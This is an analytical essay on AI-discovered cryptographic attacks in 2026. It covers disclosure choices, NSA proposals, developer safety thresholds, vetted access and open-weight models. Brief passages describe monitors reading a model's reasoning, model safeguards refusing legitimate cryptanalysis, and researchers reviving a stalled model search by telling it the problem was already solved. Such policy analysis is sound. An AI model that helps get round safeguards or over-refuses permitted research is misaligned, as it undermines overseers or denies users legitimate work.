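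An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. In an inequality from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody has a practical attack. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to change systems is safe only if nobody has a practical attack for at least 25 years.

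Publishing a practical attack would leave almost no time before attackers could use it, while withholding it gives defenders until somebody else finds it. For signatures, that delay can prevent most of the harm, because a forged signature is useless once systems stop accepting the old scheme. Delay helps less with encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded, because that person can read them once the method becomes known.

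### Three disclosures

Most security researchers try to get the benefits of both publishing and withholding through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people affected by a flaw before publishing it so they can prepare. Anthropic did this with HAWK. It sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the method and notified NIST's mailing list. No production software had to change, as The Hacker News reported, so the delay mainly gave the designers time to check the attack.

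The second case concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, lattice-based schemes that NIST has standardised. Using unreleased models, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind both. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November.

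This algorithm beats earlier attacks only on problems far larger than the ones in use. For example, a hypothetical attack taking n^100 operations would need fewer operations than one taking 2^n only once n exceeded about 1,000. At n = 256, it would need 2^800 operations, compared with 2^256 for the other attack.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel, estimated that attacking the real schemes would take at least about 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number. The group called this "galactic" but said it was reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available, though it is somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Three companion papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative, and NIST has already chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup standard.

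The review group had become public only that weekend. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that it has 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. They advise on disclosure, communicating with affected parties and preparing for broken schemes. Steve Weis, who co-wrote the HAWK paper and works at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. When it launched, the group hadn't explained how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. It gave the public an outside assessment of the lattice attack on the day the attack was published, and nobody had arranged such an assessment for HAWK.

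Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged a third set of findings in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the schemes. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers.

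| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Third set of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Candidate standard, not in use | Post-quantum standards | Cryptography in current use |
| First to hear | Designers, US government, industry partners | Outside cryptographers, US government | US government |
| Time before public notice | Four to eight weeks | Two weeks | Not disclosed |
| Published | Method and code | Papers | Existence of the weaknesses |

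### The reasons for publishing and withholding

The three decisions are consistent with a rule of publishing a method unless somebody might use it to cause harm, though neither company has stated this rule. The government's influence may also explain part of the difference between the decisions, since both companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

Anthropic published the lattice papers so that outside researchers could check the work, but outsiders can't check the third set. The closest thing to an independent check came from Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times the discovery was new and valid. He also agreed that there was no immediate threat. His assessment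 is better than the companies' word alone, but the public still has to take it on trust.

The companies defend their search for weaknesses by arguing that systems earn trust when they survive repeated attempts to break them. They also cite Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Both points support doing the research more than withholding the results, because users can't adjust their trust in a scheme without knowing whether it is affected. The companies' better argument for withholding results is that defenders need time. They backed it by committing to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

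Users can also act on partial information. If they learn that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, they can switch to those without knowing exactly what they are moving away from.

### The notices of 2 December

Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

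Much of the move to quantum-resistant encryption was already under way. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Reporters disagree about the deadlines in a June executive order. Otto gives 2030 for completing the federal move, while Matishak and Martin give 2035 overall, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

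The notices confused many people. Otto's article linked the NSA's advisory to the lattice papers, a natural guess that the companies later ruled out. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value.

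Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames partial secrecy for much of this. NIST waited until late on 3 December to post a short statement that named no affected algorithms. NIST said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire older standards on a faster timetable. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know more are sworn to secrecy. Others published guesses, and readers couldn't tell which were based on inside knowledge.

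Soghoian, an independent security expert, fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration that costs more and takes important systems offline. The danger is greatest for organisations with hundreds of systems, which must decide what to replace first without knowing which are most exposed. Britain's cyber agency tried to limit the rush by advising most users to take a measured approach.

### What the NSA is considering

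Citing two anonymous sources, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was weighing restrictions on AI-assisted cryptography research (reprinted in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The New York Times had separately reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The table separates decisions from proposals.

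| Measure | Status on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases | Decided, from 1 January 2027 |
| Faster migration of national security systems | NSA advice, issued 2 December |
| Earlier retirement of older NIST standards | Promised, no timetable yet |
| New safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Announced by the companies |
| Pauses in research at three companies | Reported, not officially confirmed |
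| Security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry | Reported proposal |
| NSA gets a first look at significant findings | Reported proposal |
| Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses | Reported proposal |

The NSA has shared its proposals with AI companies, according to the sources, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) listed the same points as unresolved on 7 December.

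### The case for limits

The government can withhold a method now and release it later, but nobody can recall a method once it is public. As long as only a few companies have models that can find serious attacks, rules for those companies would cover much of the danger without restricting most cryptographers. Seeing methods before publication would also let the NSA check classified systems that the companies know nothing about.

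Withholding a paper makes little difference if customers can get the developer's model to find the same attack again. Limits on commercial users address this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to accept this reasoning, since they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

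### The objections

Soghoian's main objection is that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the anonymous sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. A general lead in AI isn't the same as a lead in code-breaking, but the Tsinghua team's thirteen attacks show that China has strong cryptographers who know how to direct agents.

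Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to judge the results. American AI companies employ foreign experts, who might have to stop work or might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. HAWK's designers came from several countries, and their review helped to confirm the attack.

Critics also doubt that the NSA is the right gatekeeper, because it might want to use a weakness that everyone else needs fixed. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal software flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks this process is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

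The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes restrictions for similar reasons. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. One of his two main examples is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, with government agencies holding copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Castro's other main example is a NIST random-number generation standard that the NSA had secretly influenced. NIST withdrew it after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

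Both examples concern attempts to gain access to encrypted data, so they are better evidence about trust than about delaying the publication of an attack. If the NSA says that a withheld weakness poses no immediate threat, people will remember that it once promoted a weak standard.

Limits on users could also hamper defenders, who need to find the same weaknesses to repair them. Safeguards kept the CryptanalysisBench researchers from testing two leading models, and the Tsinghua team moved much of its work to open-weight models after commercial ones kept interrupting it. Malicious cryptographers could also switch to open-weight models.

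These objections are strongest against clearances and broad limits on users. Letting the government see research early is easier to defend, because Anthropic already gave it advance copies of the HAWK and lattice work. Much would depend on whether the NSA could only comment or could also block publication indefinitely.

### Earlier disputes over secret science

The NSA had a similar argument with academic cryptographers half a century ago. In 1975 its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that only the NSA had legal authority to fund work on cryptography, but the foundation's lawyers found no such law. Two years later an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might violate arms-export rules. The researchers went ahead with their talks. In 1978 the government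 imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' encryption patents and lifted them after protests.

The two sides eventually compromised. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA's chief lawyer recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, and some did. This resembles the early look now under discussion, except that researchers could ignore the NSA's advice.

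In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether open research was helping the Soviet Union. The Corson report's conclusion was that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the damaging loss of technology. The panel would have left most research unrestricted and reserved limited controls for work that met all four of its conditions:

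- The field is moving fast, and the step from research to application is short.
- The work has direct military uses.
- Sharing it would give the Soviet bloc a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or other friendly countries that have the information protect it equally well.

An AI-assisted attack on cryptography in wide use could plausibly meet the first three conditions, with today's adversaries in place of the Soviet bloc. The main disagreement is over the fourth. Altman's position makes most sense if American companies are well ahead, and Soghoian's if others will soon find the same attacks.

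President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 (1985) turned much of this thinking into policy. It requires the government to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it when national security requires control. The directive mainly covers federally funded work whose results researchers would ordinarily publish. A company's private research on an unreleased model doesn't fit that description well, so the directive may offer it little protection. Requiring clearances for privately funded mathematics would still go against the directive's general approach.

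Biologists faced the question of withholding methods in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials then struggled to find a way to give those details only to scientists and health agencies that needed them. After seeing revised papers and new information, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within about three months.

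Flu researchers had also agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Anyone who agrees to pause cryptography research might therefore ask for an end date. The comparison is limited, because repeating the flu work required a laboratory and skilled staff, whereas someone who learns the method of a practical cryptographic attack may need only a computer to carry it out.

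### The unilateralist's curse

People who find dangerous results may publish them too often, even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, in effect deciding for the whole group.

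Suppose publishing an attack would do one unit of net harm. Each finder estimates the net effect with a random error that has a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if the estimate shows a net benefit. A single finder has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one publishes is 29% with two independent finders, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position act more as the group would choose together. They can share information and deliberate, defer to a vote or a common authority, or become more cautious because others have had the same chance to act and haven't. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint decision is an example of such coordination. The review group could provide similar coordination for smaller laboratories and individuals, who have no regular contact with governments.

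The argument doesn't favour secrecy in every case. If five parties each have a veto and publication would do one unit of good, the same calculation gives a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Giving the NSA power to block publication would add another veto, and the agency has its own reasons for wanting secrecy. A collective decision also restrains only the group's members, so researchers in another country who are unaware of the agreement can still publish what they find or quietly use it.

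### When non-specialists can find the same attack

Cryptographic discoveries sometimes used to stay secret for years. By 1974, IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, the technique of tracking how differences between inputs affect outputs, but they kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, and it proved highly effective against FEAL, a Japanese cipher whose designers had not known about it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, devised essentially the RSA cryptosystem. Academics published it four years later.

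In 2026 the gaps between discovery and rediscovery were much shorter. Luo's anonymous paper on HAWK was dated 17 July, only weeks after Anthropic had told the designers about its own attack, and Ling's group believed it was close to another attack. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography that is already in use, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. The competing researchers on HAWK were specialists, so these cases show faster rediscovery, but not yet by people outside the field.

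Adding non-specialists would increase the number of people searching. If each group looking for a particular attack had a 2% chance of finding it in any month, the chance that at least one would find it within six months would be 30% with three groups and 97% with thirty. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the groups succeed or fail independently. Groups using the same model probably don't. They may all fail until a new version can find the attack, and then many may succeed within days of its release.

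Releasing a model may therefore give many people a way to find an attack whose method the developer has withheld. Safeguards can delay this, but only on models the developer controls. The cost of the HAWK project suggests that few individuals could afford a comparable search today, though the Tsinghua team's work on easier problems cost far less.

Merely announcing that a weakness exists can make it easier to find. The Tsinghua researchers revived a search by telling their model that someone had already solved the problem. The joint statement is far less specific, but readers still learn from it that there is something to find.

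A non-specialist who found a practical attack might recognise it easily, since anyone can see whether a program recovers a key, but knowing what to do next is harder. A cryptographer would probably know whom to warn and which systems rely on the scheme. An outsider might post the result online to ask whether it mattered, much as Price sent his proof to Barreto. Outsiders will also submit plausible but wrong attacks, and somebody has to sort through the reports quickly enough to notice a real one.

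Withholding a method is more useful as a short delay than as a permanent solution. The delay helps only if people use it to replace the weak cryptography, and they can plan better if they know how long it will last. Anthropic and OpenAI have given a date for moving their own systems, but not for publishing their methods.

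## Safety thresholds, vetted access and open-weight models

A developer that keeps control of a model can limit what people do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published rules for when to tighten those limits. The rules rely on thresholds, levels of ability at which the company considers a model too dangerous to offer without extra safeguards. Several thresholds depend on how much training the user has, so they show whose new abilities the companies fear. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that such rules have also served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB-53 and the EU's AI Act.

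### Whose uplift counts

The table compares thresholds for weapons and hacking in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Developer | Field | Whom the model would help | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, protection against theft |
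| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| OpenAI | Known biological and chemical threats ("High") | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | New biological threats ("Critical") | An expert, or nobody if the model and its equipment need no human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
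| OpenAI | Hacking ("High" and "Critical") | Not specified | As for biology at each level |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" | A written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google | Hacking | Not specified | The same |

OpenAI's High biological threshold refers to "novices", by which it means people who already have some relevant training. Anthropic gives the example of someone with a science or engineering degree. A history student would have less training than either company assumes, so a trial in which history students fail doesn't show that a model is below either threshold.

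None of the three companies has a separate threshold for people trained in a neighbouring field, like the theoretical computer scientist who directed the attack on HAWK. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, and some people from neighbouring fields would belong to such a team. A model reaches that threshold when it can replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

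Google sorts people by their resources rather than their training. This makes some sense for work with agents, because an outsider with enough money to try many approaches can partly make up for a lack of judgement. But a virologist and a novice who both have little money fall into the same group, although a model would probably help them in very different ways.

The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High biological threshold, Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new weapons, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline lets developers measure the combined effect of small improvements. If each of five models helped users only slightly more than the one before, a developer who compared each with its predecessor might never find a dangerous increase.

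OpenAI's hacking thresholds depend on what a model can do by itself. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention. At that point, an agent that needs no guidance can give this ability to anyone with access, so the user's skill hardly matters. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) likewise warns that many more people could become able to carry out attacks. In the same article, OpenAI reported that its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

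### What companies do at a threshold

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, it applied its High biological safeguards although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This precaution was reasonable because a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes longer than the usual interval between new models.

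OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also had monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who could interrupt anything dangerous.

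Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for further strengthening the company's safeguards: the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Three days later, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the model's release.

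The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, and 20% is a substantial loss. But the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused only partially, for less than a month. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, and outsiders can't hold a company to a standard that it is still writing. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the rewrite, because nobody had needed Critical safeguards before.

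Anthropic has moved away from automatic pauses. According to GovAI, earlier versions of its policy committed it to stop development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

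Google may likewise judge that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it allows one careless developer to lower the standard for everyone else. A capable open-weight model would have the same effect, because people can remove its safeguards.

### The gap around cryptanalysis

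None of the three companies has a threshold specifically for cryptanalysis or scientific computing. OpenAI's and Google's hacking thresholds might apply to a practical attack on a signature scheme that people use. They wouldn't obviously apply to the attack on HAWK, which nobody had adopted, or to the attack on seven-round AES, which isn't practical to run.

Anthropic sets no threshold for hacking in this policy, but it does set one for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Cryptanalysis fits that description, but Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and for now it tests for this capability only in AI research. A model could also help thousands of non-specialists do ordinary expert work without reaching the threshold, which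 concerns replacing or accelerating top specialists.

The thresholds leave a similar gap for scientific software. The group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software was not working on chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has other rules for such cases and describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. The restrictions on cryptographic attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December also seem to be separate decisions, since no published threshold clearly requires them.

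The gap may exist partly because the companies wrote these rules with mass casualties in mind. But OpenAI also counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm, and a practical attack on a signature scheme that banks and software makers all relied on could plausibly do that much damage.

### Testing novices or people with some training

Safety researchers disagree about whose uplift to measure. Those who favour testing novices point out that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people without training in biology and 200,000 with doctorates in it, and one person in a million in each group wants to kill on a large scale. On average, there would be 300 potential attackers without training and 0.2 with doctorates. Attackers with doctorates would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as those without training for the two groups to be equally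 dangerous.

A small gain for novices could matter more than a large gain for experts if there are far more novices. In an invented example, there are 300 untrained attackers, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, and an average of 0.2 trained attackers, each with a one in ten chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.003 from the untrained group and 0.02 from the trained one. If a model raised the untrained attackers' chance to one in 1,000, they would still nearly always fail, but their expected number of successes would rise to 0.3, fifteen times the figure for trained attackers.

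That gain would also be hard to detect. A trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly record no successes in either, so it would have no realistic chance of distinguishing a success rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

The argument for testing people with some training is that they will probably benefit from better models first. They know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may be able to use a better model to cause harm long before a novice can. If so, trials with novices would detect the risk late. Some past attackers also had relevant training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

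This side has a good point about timing, but there is little direct evidence on who gains more. Chan and colleagues cite an early OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and half students. It found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and the effect was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to reveal much about the difference between the two groups, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

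Specialists are also harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher with three years' experience and one with twenty are both experts, so a small randomised trial could easily end up with stronger people in one group. A crossover trial can reduce this problem by comparing each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without. Half the experts start with AI and half without. This works only if the tasks are equally difficult and doing the first doesn't help with the second.

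Whoever the participants are, Chan and colleagues want researchers to measure separately how well they find information, plan, troubleshoot, do physical work and recover from failure. Separate measurements would have been useful in Active Site's trial, where a low completion rate for the DNA task resulted largely from mistakes on a screen, although it at first seemed to reflect poor manual skill.

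For cryptanalysis, adjacent specialists seem the most useful people to test first, because they directed the work on HAWK and most of the other successes by outsiders. But testing them may give only a short warning before novices can do the same. On CryptanalysisBench, agents broke most of the designs with known weaknesses without human direction, and a novice could have started those runs. The warning should get shorter as agents take over more of the work.

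### Who gets vetted access

A developer that blocks dangerous requests also blocks people with good reasons for making them. Vetted access is meant to solve this by giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

Anthropic allows trusted users exemptions from its filters on chemical and biological requests, but its policy doesn't set out how to become a trusted user. Anthropic's (2026) page of changes to the policy includes a more detailed plan from October 2024 for judging potential partners. The company would consider their overall trustworthiness and whether their proposed use was beneficial, and it might then relax the standard safeguards for them.

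OpenAI started a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme.

A developer can confirm an applicant's identity fairly easily, but has to judge their purpose from indirect evidence, such as an employer, a publication record or a history of reporting flaws responsibly. People who work outside their own field are less likely to have any of these. Liam Price, who obtained the proof about primitive sets, had no degree in mathematics and no academic post. He didn't need to be vetted to work on number theory, but someone with the same background who wanted to look for flaws in encryption might struggle to qualify for vetted access.

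Students and researchers in poorer countries could lose the most from vetted access. They may have no institution that an American company recognises, or live where identity-checking services have poor coverage. Sanctions can rule out whole countries. Those who pass the checks still have to pay for the model, and a search that costs an American laboratory $100,000 costs a laboratory in Nairobi at least as much.

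Vetting can turn away far more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them with bad intentions, and the developer's check rejects nine of those ten. If it also rejects 5% of the honest applicants, about 500 honest people are denied access, and they make up 98% of all rejections. If applicants from well-known institutions almost always pass, nearly all of those 500 will be people from outside them.

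One malicious applicant still gets through, and one person may be enough to carry out an attack or sell the account. People can also get around the check. North Korean workers have used false identities to pass job interviews at technology companies, and the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report used stolen access to Claude. Providers therefore have to monitor what approved users do as well as vet applicants.

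### When safeguards stop legitimate cryptanalysis

Cryptographers have already complained about refusals, which Liu and colleagues give as one reason for using open-weight models. A refusal is more disruptive for an agent than for a person using a chatbot, because the person can rephrase the question in a minute, while the agent may have been building on its own results for hours when a filter stops it.

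Liu and colleagues also object that outsiders can't properly repeat research done on a closed model. The company can change or withdraw the model, whereas a researcher with a downloaded copy can keep using the same version.

Cryptanalysis requests are hard to filter because an honest researcher and a criminal would ask for the same thing. Xiaoyun Wang of Tsinghua University would pass almost any test of expertise, but American companies may be reluctant to approve a team at a Chinese university for work on breaking codes. Better vetting won't help researchers who are excluded because of their nationality or employer.

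When deciding whether a model should help, developers could give more weight to the target. Attacking a scheme with fewer rounds, a public challenge or a candidate that nobody uses yet puts no one's data at immediate risk, so models could help without knowing who the user is. This wouldn't be completely safe, because a technique that works on a weakened cipher sometimes extends to the full one, and users could disguise a real target as an exercise. But it would let students learn the subject the way professionals do.

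### How long restriction can hold

These restrictions apply only to models that developers control, and better chips and training methods make it cheaper each year to build an equally capable model. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown analysed the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More people can afford to train a model that reaches a given level of performance (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before (the performance effect). Those who spend the most therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

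Suppose a leader spends L on a model, a follower can spend F, and the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of r each year. The follower can then match the leader's model after log(L/F) / log(r) years. If L is $1 billion and F is $10 million, this takes about 4.2 years when the cost falls threefold each year and two years when it falls tenfold.

If neither budget changes, the follower never catches up with the leader's newest model. In the 4.2 years the follower needs to match one model, the amount of effective training the leader can buy for $1 billion grows 100-fold. Restriction can therefore keep the newest capabilities scarce but does little about those from a few years ago. The delay gives leading developers time to study a new danger and warn others, but the dangerous capability eventually becomes cheap.

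Open-weight models can spread capabilities much sooner, because people who download a model don't have to train one. The timing then depends on when a developer that can afford the training publishes the model, rather than on when followers can afford to train their own. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average.

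That estimate is more than a year old and averages over many kinds of task, so the lag in any one field may be different. CryptanalysisBench gives a rough idea of the lag in code-breaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, broke nine of the 49 designs with known weaknesses. By July 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 broke 32, so an open model overtook Sonnet 4.5 in less than ten months. GLM-5.2 was still well behind Claude Mythos 5 on the harder designs.

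The real head start may be longer than a comparison of public models suggests, because developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. But an outsider doesn't need the best model for every problem. Liu and colleagues got their thirteen results partly with open-weight models and spent less than $1,000 on model use.

Developers can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so some try to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues cite researchers who partly restored the missing ability by training the model further, though the result was modest. They also cite a survey of specialised AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of the tools judged potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Rules for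 general-purpose models don't cover most of these tools.

### The argument for open models

Liu and colleagues think the tools for testing cryptography should be public. They want an "Open Oracle", an open and auditable public system that anyone can use to look for weaknesses. They argue from Kerckhoffs's principle that nobody should have to trust a company's closed model to judge whether a cipher is secure, just as nobody should have to trust a cipher whose design is secret.

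Their practical argument is that designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years, while software can repeat an attack as fast as computers allow. Designers would therefore be better off finding weaknesses before anyone adopts a scheme, and for that they need tools at least as good as the attackers'. Specialists have also concentrated on a few famous standards such as AES, leaving many less prominent schemes almost unexamined, and cheap agents could examine all of them.

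The comparison with Kerckhoffs's principle is limited because the principle lets defenders publish a design while keeping the key secret, whereas a public attack tool gives everyone the same power. The case for openness is therefore strongest for new schemes, where a published attack protects future users, and weakest for old schemes that are hard to replace. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't make the model fully auditable. Researchers can run it and study its internal workings, but they can't tell how it will behave just by reading billions of numbers.

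American politicians have other concerns about the same models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs acknowledged that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, and named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. But they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

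The two arguments conflict less than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues used Chinese open-weight models, but their argument for openness would apply equally well to an American model. The committee chairs object mainly to depending on China and favour open models from American developers. Neither proposal would keep attack tools away from malicious outsiders. A criminal could download an open American model just as easily, and barring Chinese models from government work would not stop someone from running one at home.

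### Preparing for wide access

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, doubts that governments can keep a dangerous AI capability scarce for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reproducing a capability falls too quickly and that controls would have to become ever more intrusive. She focuses instead on the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with a new capability and that capability becoming widely available, which she argues society should use to strengthen its defences.

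Developers can lengthen the buffer a little by testing models early and giving defenders access first. OpenAI says that models with Astra's abilities should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. If a developer recognised a dangerous capability two months before release and open models matched it four months after, defenders would have six months. That is enough time to repair many software flaws if the developer warns the right people at the start.

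In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also put resilience ahead of restriction. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge reform of institutions. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, defenders should prepare first for attacks that an outsider can easily test, such as a program that recovers a key.

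The main objection is that some systems can't adapt in time. Google partly accepts this when it explains how well developers should protect their models from theft. It notes that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build. For hacking, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help, so it doesn't think the highest levels of security justify the harm to innovation.

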